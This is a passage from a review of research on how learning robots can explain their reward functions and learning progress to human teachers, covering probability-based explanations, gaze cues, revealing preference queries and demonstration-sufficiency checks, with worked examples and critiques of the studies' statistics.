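The demonstration scores for the colours are the exception. Sanneman and colleagues offer two explanations. First, some people found the best route by luck even when the map was useless, which would weaken any correlation. Second, the heat map for the grid lay on the squares that people had to cross, while the map for the colours was separate from the task, so people had to look up what each colour was worth and then work out a route. Someone who owns a coffee robot and hears "0.1 for laptop distance" has a similar problem, and might do better with a shaded area on the table showing where the robot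 will carry the cup.

A designer could first decide how much workload a person can accept, which limits the explanation's complexity, and then use these results to choose the least distorted explanation within that limit. But distortion here means error in predicting the robot's reward. Laptop distance has little effect on the coffee robot's reward, so it would be among the first details an efficient explanation leaves out.

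### Explanations people like

In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) had people without technical training rate a robot's explanations, which gave either a Q-value or a probability of success. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a certain action in a certain situation and following the policy from then on. Robots that learn by trial and error often choose the action with the highest Q-value. Asked why it had turned right, a simulated robot could answer that moving right had "a Q-value of 0.621", or that moving right gave it an 89.7 per cent probability of reaching the table.

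Half of the questions were direct, like this one. The other half were counterfactual, about why the robot had not done something else, and the robot answered them with the numbers for both actions.

The researchers recruited 228 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 183 who had not rushed. Each saw eight actions in four scenarios, the last of them with a real Nao humanoid robot, and rated one explanation of each action from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful). The software chose at random whether it used Q-values or probabilities. These are the average ratings from the 84 people who put their own expertise in machine learning at 0 to 2 out of 10, and from the 22 who put it at 8 to 10:

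| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value, standalone | 1.38 | 7.41 |
| Q-value, counterfactual | 2.50 | 7.26 |
| Probability, standalone | 7.25 | 8.58 |
| Probability, counterfactual | 7.88 | 8.15 |

Non-experts found Q-values almost useless and greatly preferred probabilities. The evidence that they preferred counterfactual explanations is much weaker. Each action came with only one type of question, so people rated standalone and counterfactual explanations of different actions. Some counterfactual cases were also very clear-cut, such as a 100 per cent chance of reaching the table against none. The statistical tests don't establish a preference either, because Cruz and colleagues compared each average with the middle of the scale and not with the other kind of explanation.

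The study also had no test of comprehension, which the researchers plan to add. Without one, a high rating shows only that people liked the explanation. They may even have liked it because of a misunderstanding. One of the methods that Cruz and colleagues used to obtain the probabilities converts Q-values with a formula:

P = ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

Here R is the total reward for finishing the task, and the software limits the result to between 0 and 1. With R at 1, a Q-value of 0.621 becomes 89.7 per cent. An action with a tenth of the maximum return becomes a 50 per cent chance of success. Most listeners would take this to mean that the robot succeeds half the time, but the robot may not have counted its successes.

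An accurate probability would reveal little about what a robot values. Suppose the coffee robot explains that path C has a 99 per cent chance of delivering the cup and path D a 98 per cent chance. This explanation is short, clear and counterfactual, and the owner might well rate it highly, but they would still not know that the robot gives the laptop a tenth of the weight.

These formats do less well in studies of how people use explanations than they do in the ratings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a large experiment in which people worked with software agents. Counterfactual explanations helped, but confidence scores, which resemble a probability of success, had shortcomings. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) concludes that comparing a policy with the one a person expected is not enough to explain the policy effectively.

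Combining forms of explanation may help. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 non-experts watched a program play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars that broke down its expected return into types of reward, some saw maps of the parts of the game that most influenced it, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only those who saw both understood the program significantly better than those who saw neither. Perhaps the bars meant little to people who did not know which part of the game each bar referred to.

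### When the robot's features have no names

Stating the weights works only if the robot and the person use the same features. If the robot measures the laptop's distance from its hand and the owner thinks of its distance from the cup, they can agree on the weight and still disagree about the path. The problem is often worse with modern robots, many of which learn their reward with a neural network that turns camera images directly into a score. None of the network's millions of numbers has to correspond to "distance to the laptop". Sanneman and Shah acknowledge that it may be impossible to explain such a reward function directly.

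They suggest that the robot could show its behaviour instead, which needs no shared vocabulary. Researchers can also test the result without naming any features. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) measures how well a reward function matches a person's preferences by comparing how the two rank different behaviours. But an owner who watches the robot still interprets what they see in terms of their own features. If the network is reacting to glare from the screen, an owner who sees the robot keep a cup away from an open laptop will probably conclude that it is protecting the laptop, and be surprised when it carries coffee over a closed one.

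Another possibility is to translate the network's scores into features that people know. For their abstractions, Sanneman and Shah planned to define a set of concepts in advance and use regression to find the weights whose total comes closest to the network's scores. The owner would get a short list with familiar names, but the list is an approximation and can repeat the mistake about the glare. If the laptop was open in every situation used for the regression, laptop distance would receive a substantial weight because it went together with glare. Checking the approximation in new situations, including some with the laptop closed, would expose the error but would not provide the missing feature.

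A robot can also learn that feature from its owner. *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (2025) describes a method for learning from the moments when a person steps in to correct the robot. The robot learns a feature that describes the failure in terms a person can understand, then uses it to adjust its policy. In an experiment with 48 people and a robot doing household tasks, adding these features improved the robot's performance and participants' ratings of workload and usability.

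This reverses the usual order, since the person's feedback comes first and supplies the words for the explanation. It suits an owner who can see that the cup is too close to the laptop but doesn't know what the robot measures. However, the robot has to make the mistake, or at least begin to, before it can name the feature. Once the robot has the feature, the owner still needs to find out how the robot weighs it against spill safety.

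## A robot that shows its guess while it is being taught

When someone teaches a robot by demonstration, the robot mostly watches, so the teacher sees little of what it has learned until the lesson is over. A human pupil would nod, look puzzled or reach for the wrong thing. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) wanted learning machines to reveal their internal state similarly, through gestures, gaze and hesitation.

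Thomaz (2006) tested gaze in her doctoral thesis. More than 75 people played an online game in which they taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by trial and error. Players could reward or punish its actions, and could also click on an object to suggest what it should use next, which Thomaz called guidance. In one version of the game, when Sophie's software rated several actions as about equally good, Sophie looked at the object involved in each one for a second before acting. A long series of looks meant that no action was rated clearly best.

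With the gaze, 48 per cent of players' guidance came when Sophie had three or more such options, compared with 36 per cent without it. The share that came when Sophie had three or fewer fell from 85 to 79 per cent (moments with exactly three options count in both shares). Players therefore gave more of their help when Sophie needed it. Timing may explain part of the effect. The gaze made Sophie wait longer when it had more options, giving players more time to click, while without it the wait was always the same.

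A second experiment in the thesis shows more directly how gaze can expose a mistake. Eighteen people taught Leonardo, a robot with an expressive face, the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. For half of them, Leonardo looked where they pointed, nodded, and made a confused gesture when it had not understood. For the others, it looked straight ahead and moved only when the task required it. In sessions with at least two errors, the task took 112 seconds on average when Leonardo gave these cues and 293 seconds when it did not (p = 0.008), although the difference across all sessions was not quite significant (p = 0.082). If people wanted to name the blue button but saw Leonardo looking at the red one, they could name the red one first.

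*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. Each time the teacher picks up an object, the robot looks at where it expects the object to go. The teacher doesn't have to stop and test the robot, or let it take control of the lesson by asking questions. The "feedback" in the title is the robot's signal to the teacher, which this report counts as an explanation. The paper cites the work on Sophie as showing that gaze led people to give more informative rewards, but the thesis experiment found that people's guidance was better timed.

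### How a belief becomes a look

The task is to sort objects into three bins. The robot can measure features such as how far each bin is from the object and whether their shapes match, but it doesn't know how much weight the teacher gives them. As before, it keeps a belief over candidate sets of weights and assumes that the teacher is Boltzmann-rational. Each set of weights therefore gives every bin a probability, and the robot averages these according to its belief:

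P(bin) = Σ b(w) × P(bin | w)

Here b(w) is the probability that the robot gives to the weights w. The robot looks at the bin with the highest result, and turns its head at a speed that depends on how probable that bin is:

speed = maximum speed × P(bin)

In an invented example, the robot considers only two sets of weights. It gives a probability of 0.7 to the set that amounts to "sort by shape" and 0.3 to the one that amounts to "use the nearest bin". Each rule gives the bin it favors a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05. The teacher picks up a round object that lies next to the square bin.

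| Bin | Under "sort by shape" | Under "nearest bin" | Robot's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round (same shape) | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645 |
| Square (nearest) | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.305 |
| Triangular | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The robot turns to look at the round bin at 64.5 per cent of full speed. If the teacher puts the object there, Bayes' rule raises the robot's belief that the rule is to sort by shape from 0.7 to about 0.98, and the robot will turn at 88 per cent of full speed for the next object of this kind. If the teacher uses the square bin instead, its belief in the "nearest bin" rule rises to about 0.89, and next time the robot will turn to look at the nearest bin at 80 per cent of full speed.

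As with the first coffee table, the teacher has to pick an object for which the two rules predict different bins. Otherwise, the robot's look doesn't show what it believes about the rules. When a round object lies next to the round bin, both rules predict that bin, and the robot turns towards it at 90 per cent of full speed whatever it believes. The teacher sees a quick, correct guess and may conclude that the robot has understood.

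The robot's gaze is an explanation by behaviour, in Sanneman and Shah's terms, but it shows only a destination. If the coffee robot looked at the spot where it expected its owner to set down the cup, its gaze would be the same for path C, which passes the laptop, as for path D. Each demonstration in Huang and colleagues' study was a single placement, and they acknowledge that gaze may convey less in tasks with more possible actions.

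### What simulated teachers gained

Before involving people, Huang and colleagues calculated how much an ideal teacher could gain from seeing the robot's guesses. A teacher who already knows exactly what the robot believes doesn't need to see them, so the researchers made each simulated teacher wrong about the robot in one of three ways. The robot might start with a strong preference for certain weights, lack a feature, or learn separate weights for each bin. The robot could learn the task only in the first case.

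The researchers compared three kinds of teacher. The first picked examples at random. The second kept an estimate of the robot's weights, corrected that estimate when the robot's guess contradicted it, and chose the example that would improve the robot most. The third, the most sophisticated, also kept a list of robots it might be teaching, with different starting beliefs or features, and judged each by how well that robot explained the guesses. They scored the robot by the average probability it gave to the correct bin across all 50 objects.

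Seeing the robot's guesses led to better examples only when the teacher was wrong about the robot's starting belief, but it improved the teacher's knowledge of the robot in more situations. The two teachers that tracked the robot overestimated how well it would do when they could not see its guesses. When they could, their estimates were accurate in most cases, including cases where the robot could not learn the task, so such a teacher can at least recognise when further lessons are pointless.

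These simulations favoured the teachers, which had the robot's exact learning rule. The most sophisticated teacher also always had the true robot on its list and could measure the speed of a look very precisely. Suppose it starts with odds of 10 to 1 that the robot is unbiased, with its belief split evenly between the two sorting rules, rather than biased, with a belief of 0.9 in "nearest bin". If the robot then looks at the nearest bin, the direction alone would reduce those odds only to about 6 to 1. But the unbiased robot would turn at 47.5 per cent of full speed and the biased one at 81.5 per cent. With the researchers' settings, that difference is nearly seven standard deviations, so a single look would be enough to tell the two robots apart. People turned out to make much less use of speed.

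### Eighty-seven people and a virtual learner

For the online study, Huang and colleagues recruited 87 people on Mechanical Turk. The screen showed three bins, each surrounded by an inner and an outer ring of objects. Inner-ring objects belonged in the nearest bin, and outer-ring objects belonged in the bin of the same shape. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before teaching them to a virtual learner. They taught by clicking on objects, which moved to the correct bins, and tried to use as few examples as possible.

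Each participant first taught a learner that gave no sign of its guesses, then one that did. The second learner moved towards the bin it predicted and said that the object belonged there, so its guess was clear. After the object had moved, the learner acknowledged any mistake.

Each participant taught one of three kinds of learner. One started with no preference among the possible weights, one strongly preferred the nearest bin, and one had no feature for shape, so it could never learn the outer-ring rule. In another variation, the learner moved at a constant speed no matter how sure it was.

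To measure how accurately people judged the learner, the researchers asked them how well it had understood each rule, rescaled the answer to between 0 and 1, and subtracted the learner's actual performance on the objects that the rule covered. Someone who gave the learner 0.9 on a rule where it scored 0.6 would be 0.3 too optimistic. The table shows how the results changed when the learner showed its guesses.

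| Learner | People's estimates of the learner | Examples they chose | Learner's final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No starting preference | More accurate for both rules (p = 0.001 and 0.002) | No clear change | No difference |
| Prefers the nearest bin | No significant change | More from the outer ring | Better |
| No shape feature | More accurate for the outer-ring rule (p < 0.0001) | More from the outer ring, and more in total | Worse |

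Better understanding of the learner and better teaching did not go together. People gained a better idea of what the unbiased learner knew, but it learned no more from them. They taught the biased learner better, even though their estimates of what it knew did not measurably improve. Their teaching could improve because a teacher only has to notice that the learner keeps moving to the wrong bin for outer-ring objects and then show it more of them, without judging how well it has mastered each rule.

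Showing its guesses made the learner without the shape feature do worse. Its teachers saw it fail on the outer ring and kept giving it examples of a rule it could not represent. These examples probably did harm because such a learner can only account for them by relying less on distance, which it needs for the inner ring. The researchers consider it more important here that people recognised the learner's limits. People did find it much easier to tell what a learner did not know when it showed its guesses, but they recognised this learner's limits only after the extra examples had made it worse.

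The evidence on performance is less certain than the p-values suggest. With two lessons each, 87 people produce 174 final scores, but the reported test has 1,925 degrees of freedom. The test seems to have treated many measurements from the same lesson as independent, which exaggerates certainty. Everyone also taught the silent learner first and the learner that showed its guesses second. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who saw the guesses first would have carried what they learned into the silent lesson. They gave everyone a practice task beforehand, but a group that taught two silent learners would have shown how much people improve with practice alone.

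Varying the speed did not significantly affect the learner's performance, the number of examples or the choice of ring. People who saw a constant speed tended to overestimate how well the learner knew the outer-ring rule, perhaps because the learner always looked equally sure. But they found it easier to know when to stop teaching and were happier to teach the learner again.

### Seventeen people and a PR2

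The researchers then repeated the task with real objects and a PR2, a research robot with two arms and a movable head. They tested only the case that had worked best online, in which the robot starts with a strong preference for the nearest bin. The robot now showed its guess only by turning its head. Seventeen students each taught the robot twice, first without this gaze and then with it, and were told that the robot had been reset in between. The researchers didn't explain what the gaze meant because they wanted to know whether people would understand it naturally.

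Nine of the 17 realised that the gaze reflected what the robot believed about the sorting rule. The others thought the robot was watching where the object had come from, or acknowledging the demonstration. When the robot looked down at the bin in front of it, the movement resembled a nod.

For the nine who understood the gaze, the results partly matched those online. They chose a larger share of outer-ring objects when they could see the gaze (p < 0.02), and the robot performed better (p = 0.01). Their estimates of the robot became more accurate for the inner-ring rule (p = 0.0035) but not for the outer-ring rule. None of these improvements appeared among the eight who misread the gaze. Neither group gave significantly fewer or more examples, and hardly anyone noticed that the head's speed varied.

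The people who misread the gaze still found it easier to tell what the robot knew (p = 0.049) and when to stop teaching (p = 0.036). A study relying only on these ratings would have found a benefit for all 17 people, including eight whose teaching did not improve.

Dividing people by whether they understood the robot's gaze also makes it harder to separate cause from effect. The robot always predicted that an object would go in the nearest bin. For an inner-ring object, that bin was correct, so the robot's look could be mistaken for an acknowledgment of the demonstration. Only an outer-ring object could make the robot look at the wrong bin, which revealed that the look was a prediction. People who understood the gaze may therefore have chosen more outer-ring objects because they understood it, or they may have come to understand it by choosing those objects. Huang and colleagues advise treating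 the results as trends because the sample was small and consisted of students at one university.

### When nobody says what the look means

A robot's gaze can mean different things. Leonardo used its gaze to follow people, to show which button it had registered and to hand back the turn, while Sophie used it to list its options. A PR2 owner who is used to how people or other robots use gaze could reasonably misread the PR2's. Huang and colleagues find it encouraging that about half of their participants understood such a simple signal, but a household robot would need more than a signal that half its owners misread.

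A misread signal can also change how people teach. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) had 59 adults with little or no experience of robots teach everyday actions to a humanoid whose gaze followed the object, wandered at random or stayed fixed. People believed the robot was trying to copy them, but the researchers had decided its responses in advance. They concluded that the robot's behaviour shaped the demonstrations. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) reviewed 20 papers on robot teaching, including this one. They found that people exaggerate their movements and adjust their timing for robots that only appear to learn, and they recommend matching the robot's cues to what it is actually learning.

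The PR2's gaze came directly from its belief, but people still misread it, so an accurate signal also has to be recognisable as a prediction. The simplest remedy would be to tell the teacher at the start: "When you pick something up, I'll look at the bin where I think it goes." Huang and colleagues leave this to future work, so their study does not show how much it would help. The robot could also state its first few guesses aloud, as the virtual learner did, and switch to gaze once the teacher has seen it guess wrong. Speed seems a poor way to convey doubt. Looking back and forth between two bins, as Sophie looked at each of its options, might be easier to notice.

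### Knowing when to stop

A teacher can stop before the robot has learned the right weights, or waste time by giving more demonstrations than it needs. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) measures the teacher's efficiency by dividing how well the robot has learned the task by the number of demonstrations. If a robot handles 80 per cent of cases after four demonstrations and 82 per cent after eight, the figure falls from 20 percentage points per demonstration to about 10.

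In principle, a teacher can use the guesses to decide when to stop. Once the robot predicts the right bin for several objects that the plausible rules would sort differently, more examples will add little. If it keeps making the same mistake despite many examples, the teacher should also stop, because the robot seems unable to learn the rule. But the online participants did not report that the guesses made it easier to know when to stop, and those with the unteachable learner went on for longer.

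The robot can also work out for itself whether it has seen enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have it draw many possible sets of weights from its belief. For each set, it calculates the regret of its current policy if those weights were the teacher's:

regret = (V(best) − V(robot)) / (V(best) − V(random))

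V is the expected return of the best policy, the robot's policy or a policy that acts at random, so a regret of 1 means the robot does no better than acting at random. The teacher sets a limit on regret, such as 0.3, and a level of confidence, such as 95 per cent. With 1,000 sets of weights, the robot announces that it has enough demonstrations once its regret is within the limit for about 960 of them. The ten or so above 950, which is 95 per cent of the sets, allow for sampling error.

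Eleven people tried this on two simple online tasks. Under the regret rule, they had to demonstrate what to do in 22 per cent of the possible situations in one task and 25 per cent in the other. Two simpler rules required between 45 and 69 per cent. One ended the teaching when the policy had not changed for three demonstrations, and the other when the policy matched a set of demonstrations the robot had set aside for testing. People rated the policies taught under the regret rule slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

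Watching the guesses also lets the teacher test the robot without setting any demonstrations aside, because the robot guesses first and then learns from the same example. The teacher can also catch an error that the robot's own calculation would miss. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the teacher use the same features. A robot with no feature for shape cannot learn the correct weights, so it could become confident in the wrong ones and announce that it had seen enough demonstrations. If it still showed its guesses, the teacher could check this claim by picking up a round object next to the square bin.

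## Questions that show what the robot has already learned

When a robot learns by asking which of two paths a person prefers, its software usually chooses the paths, whereas a person who teaches by demonstration chooses the examples. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) point out in *Here's What I've Learned* that these questions also work as explanations, because people use them to judge what the robot has learned.

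Their example is a robot arm that puts away dishes. Its owner wants it to stack the dishes and to carry them close to the table so they won't break if they fall. After a few answers, the robot is confident about the stacking but unsure how high to carry the dishes. It then shows one path that stays low and ends on the stack, and another that stays high and leaves the dishes somewhere else. The question is meant to settle the height, but the paths also differ in stacking, so the owner thinks the robot is unsure about both. The owner may keep teaching it to stack, which it has already learned, or refuse to let it work alone.

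### Questions that are easy to answer

One common method, volume removal, looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that such a question can be too hard to answer. Suppose a robot considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the one its owner prefers. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second divides the possibilities in half, but the owner couldn't tell those speeds apart. The paper also proves that, by this method's own measure, no question scores higher than one with two identical options. The method works in practice only because the software that searches for the best question usually returns a different one.

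Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

The first term is high when the robot cannot predict which option the person will pick. The second is high when the person would find it hard to choose even knowing what they want. Suppose the dish robot thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer low or high carrying. If both paths have the same average height, the owner will choose at random regardless of their preference. Both uncertainties are one bit, so the gain is zero. If one path is low and the other high, and the owner picks the one they prefer 95 per cent of the time, the robot's uncertainty is still one bit but the owner's is only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

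The method also has the robot stop asking questions when none is worth what it would take, such as the owner's time.

Fifteen people tried the method in simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 tried it with a Fetch robot. Each answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in every task (p < 0.005). In the driving and throwing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the software learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

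Easier questions therefore seem to have improved people's feedback. But information gain does not measure what a person learns about the robot, and Bıyık and colleagues did not measure this either. Suppose the dish robot showed its owner a low path and a high path that left the dishes equally far from the stack. The stacking error would lower both paths' scores by the same amount, so the owner's answer would reveal just as much about height as it would without the error. But the owner would probably think the robot had not learned to stack at all.

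### How a person reads a question

To predict what the owner will think, Habibian and colleagues first summarise what the robot knows. The software works out the best path for each candidate set of weights in the robot's belief and records its features. The average of these features describes what the robot would do if it started work now, and their standard deviation, or spread, shows how sure it is. For the dish robot, the summary could be:

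| | Stacking distance | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spread | 0 | 0.3 |

Every plausible set of weights leads to a path that ends on the stack, so both numbers for stacking distance are 0. The best height varies widely between sets of weights.

The researchers then assume that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned. If z is a possible summary of the robot's knowledge, the person thinks the robot would ask question Q with probability

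P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

Here μ and σ are the average and spread of the features across the paths in the question. A question fits a robot that knows how to stack if both paths end on the stack, and a robot that is unsure if they end in different places. The person remembers only the last k questions and applies Bayes' rule to them. For simplicity, the model has the person assume that the robot learned nothing between those questions.

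Habibian and colleagues describe three kinds of question for the dish robot. The numbers in brackets are invented values for each path's stacking distance and average height.

| Question | First path | Second path | What the answer reveals about height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Low all the way, on the stack (0, 0.1) | High all the way, off the stack (0.8, 0.9) | Whether the owner prefers low or high |
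| Revealing | Low at first, then high, on the stack (0, 0.5) | High at first, then low, on the stack (0, 0.5) | Nothing, because the average heights are equal |
| Combined | Low all the way, on the stack (0, 0.1) | High at first, then down to the table, on the stack (0, 0.7) | Whether the owner prefers low or high |

Suppose the owner starts out undecided between the correct summary above and one in which the robot is also unsure about stacking, with an average distance of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4. If the constant of proportionality is the same for both, one informative question reduces the owner's belief in the correct summary from 50 to 42 per cent, and three reduce it to 28 per cent. One revealing or combined question instead raises it to 58 per cent, and three of either kind raise it to 72 per cent.

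The example slightly overstates how useful the informative question is to the robot. An owner who likes dishes carried high but also wants them stacked has to decide which matters more. If they choose the low path to get the dishes stacked, the robot may draw the wrong conclusion about height. The combined question avoids this because both paths end on the stack.

To find such questions, the software gives each candidate a score:

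score = information gain + λ × person's belief in the correct summary after the question

The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to helping the person understand it. When λ is zero, the robot asks the questions that Bıyık and colleagues recommend. When λ is very high, it considers only how much its questions reveal about what it has learned. The scouts' designers faced a similar choice and prioritized revealing proposals over fast learning.

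Habibian and colleagues prove that the information gain shrinks towards zero as the robot learns, provided the person's preferences stay fixed and their answers are consistent with them. The second term therefore has increasing influence on which question the robot asks, and the questions shift from mainly gathering information to mainly showing the person what the robot has learned.

### Surveys and simulations

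In an online survey, 50 people watched videos of a robot arm asking about three preferences: how high it should move, how far it should stay from a ball, and whether it should finish above a bowl. They saw six sets of three questions and, after each set, rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot understood each preference. The robot was unsure about height in every set and also about distance from the ball in half of them. People rated the robot's understanding lower for the preferences it was unsure about (p < 0.001).

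The software had chosen every question to reveal as much as possible about what the robot had learned. The survey therefore shows that people can interpret such questions, but it provides no evidence that ordinary questions mislead them. In a second survey, another 50 people understood the robot about equally well whether each question conveyed its knowledge of one preference or of all three (p = 0.66). The researchers expect that questions conveying all the preferences at once would be harder to interpret if there were more than three.

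They then simulated 100 people, each answering 20 questions, in a task with a robot arm and another with a self-driving car. They compared the combined method with random questions, purely revealing questions, and purely informative questions from the method of Bıyık and colleagues.

| Questions | How fast the robot learned | How well the simulated person knew what it had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Slowly | Poorly |
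| Informative | Quickly | Poorly |
| Revealing | Slowly | Well |
| Combined | Quickly | Well |

The results in the right-hand column partly follow from the design of the simulation, because the simulated people used the same formula to interpret questions that the software used to choose them. The left-hand column is more useful because it shows that the robot could take the person's understanding into account without learning noticeably more slowly. Even with λ at 0.5, the lowest value above zero that the researchers tested, the robot's questions revealed more of what it had learned than purely informative questions did.

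Simulated people's idea of the robot did not improve over time when they considered only the latest question, but when they considered the last three, it eventually became about as accurate as the revealing method allowed. So a single well-chosen question is probably not enough to show an owner what a robot knows.

### Twenty people and a Fetch robot

Ten people taught a real Fetch robot to stack dishes, mark targets on a table and sort objects onto shelves. They taught each task twice, once with informative questions and once with combined ones, and answered eight questions each time. They could choose either path or say they didn't know. The robot then performed what it had learned.

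People found the combined questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on the parts of the task that the robot was unsure about (p < 0.01 for each). They saw no significant difference in how well the final behaviour matched their preferences (p = 0.233). The combined questions made people feel better informed without clearly changing what the robot learned. The p-values should be read with some caution because the tests, with 78 degrees of freedom for ten people, seem to have the same flaw as those in the online gaze study.

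These ratings also can't show whether people were right about what the robot had learned. Habibian and colleagues tested whether they were with ten new participants, who taught the robot which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or back. The software never learned which cup people wanted, whatever they answered. After 12 questions, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the robot had learned each preference.

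With the combined questions, people correctly recognised that the robot had learned the preferences for shelf and position but not for the cup. With the informative questions, they gave middling ratings for all three, so they were in doubt even about the two the robot had learned. The differences were significant for each preference (p < 0.001).

The same ten people also taught the robot to stack dishes and decided when it was ready to work alone. The researchers counted it as ready when its regret fell below 0.2, which usually happened after two to four questions. With the combined questions, people stopped teaching after about six. With the informative questions, nobody felt confident enough to stop before the maximum of 12. One participant kept changing their preferences, so it was unclear when the robot was ready for them.

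The most practical benefit in the study is that people answered about six fewer questions. They did so because they were better at deciding when to stop, and their answers may have been no better. They still answered two to four more questions than they had to, which is plausible if people need about three questions to form an accurate idea of the robot.

The robot in the sorting task was unsure which cup to pick up, so its questions could show this. But suppose the dish robot is sure that bowls go on top of plates, and its owner wants them kept apart. A revealing question would show two paths that both put a bowl on the plates. The owner would notice the mistake but couldn't correct it, because they could only pick one of the paths or say they didn't know. A question that varied where the bowl went would make the robot look less sure than it was, but would let the owner choose the right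 place. Revealing questions therefore work best if the person can also reject both options or demonstrate a better one.

Participants also said they sometimes didn't know which part of a question to focus on, for example when one path had the right height and the other stacked the dishes correctly. Habibian and colleagues suspect that a question can show several things the robot has learned but should ask about only one preference at a time. They left this idea to later research.

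### Making progress visible

*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why purely informative questions can leave people unconvinced. If two paths score equally under the robot's current weights, the robot can't predict which one the person will choose, so the answer is informative. But choosing questions this way tends to produce pairs of equally mediocre paths. As the robot's weights approach the correct ones, these paths look mediocre to the person too, so the person sees little sign that their answers have helped.

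Their method starts with a range of possible behaviours and shifts it towards those that the person ranks highly. It then divides the range into groups and shows the behaviour at the centre of each, so the options improve over time but remain easy to tell apart. Fourteen people used it to teach one robot to hand over objects and another to express emotions through gestures. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated how much the robot adapted to them at 5.18, compared with 4.48 for information gain (p = 0.009). They also preferred the new method overall, although they did not find it significantly easier to use.

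With every method, participants could press a button to see the robot's current best guess. They still rated the robots differently, so the choice of questions mattered even when people could check that guess. However, Dennler and colleagues did not test whether people knew what the robot had learned. A robot that shows better options over time may seem to adapt well even if the person is wrong about what it has not yet learned.

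### Telling first, then letting the person choose the lesson

A combined question has to gather information and show what the robot has learned at the same time. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, separate these two tasks. The robot first shows a pair of arrangements to convey something it has learned. The person then builds their own pair, with one arrangement better than the other, to teach the robot something new.

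Letting the person choose which options to compare can speed up learning. A robot that asks about two options gains at most one bit of information per answer on average, because it doesn't know which answer it will get. A teacher who knows the goal can choose a pair that rules out more than half of the remaining possibilities. In simulations, ideal teachers needed about half as many rounds as a robot that chose its own questions.

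This advantage depends on the teacher knowing what the robot has already learned. In a household, one person might teach the robot on Monday where the cup goes, and another might waste a lesson on it on Thursday. When four simulated teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, they lost part of their advantage, needing about 1.1 rounds per feature instead of 0.8.

The researchers compared two ways for the robot to choose what to show. It could summarise its own belief, or estimate what the teacher thought the robot knew and correct the teacher's biggest misunderstanding. If the teacher didn't realise the robot had learned about the cup, the second method would show them where the robot now thinks the cup goes. In the simulations, these corrections cut the number of rounds to about 0.95 per feature, while the summaries stopped helping once there were 20 features.

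In an online experiment, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. They took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot's final weights were closer to the correct ones with corrections than with no statements (d = 0.30) or with summaries (d = 0.24). Both differences are small, where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

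The final weights also depended on the simulated teacher's lessons, so the researchers looked separately at how much regret fell during the participants' own turns. It still fell more with corrections than with no statements (d = 0.24, p = 0.038), but not significantly more than with summaries (d = 0.07, p = 0.476). The experiment therefore provides some evidence that people give better feedback when a robot shows them what it has learned, but little evidence that the robot also needs to estimate what they already believe.

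### Adding a sentence to the question

A robot can also make its question clearer by adding a sentence that names the feature it is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested this with 12 people on the simulated coffee task. The added sentence led the robot to learn a better reward function (p < 0.001), and people found the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. However, people did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their overall rankings showed no clear preference for the explanations.

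In simulation, directing attention to a single feature helped at first but could slow or reverse progress later. The robot learned what the person wanted for that feature, but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

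## Showing teachers where a learned skill works and fails

A robot that asks questions reveals what it has learned through the options it offers. A robot that learns from demonstrations can do this more directly, by running its current policy while the teacher watches after each round of teaching. A few runs cover only a small part of what the robot may have to do, so the software must choose which runs to show. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) tested one way of choosing them, measuring both how well teachers could predict the robot's behavior and how well the robot learned.

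### Five runs after each round

Participants taught a simulated robot to reach one of two goals on a grid within a limited number of moves. They had to guide it to the preferred goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise to the other one. They chose where each demonstration began. Each move had a 20 per cent chance of going sideways, so even careful demonstrations were imperfect.

After every five demonstrations, the software used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function, then computed a policy from it. The reward function had a weight for each square and no other features. Few people could work out from a list of these weights where the robot would go, so showing them its behaviour makes sense for this task.

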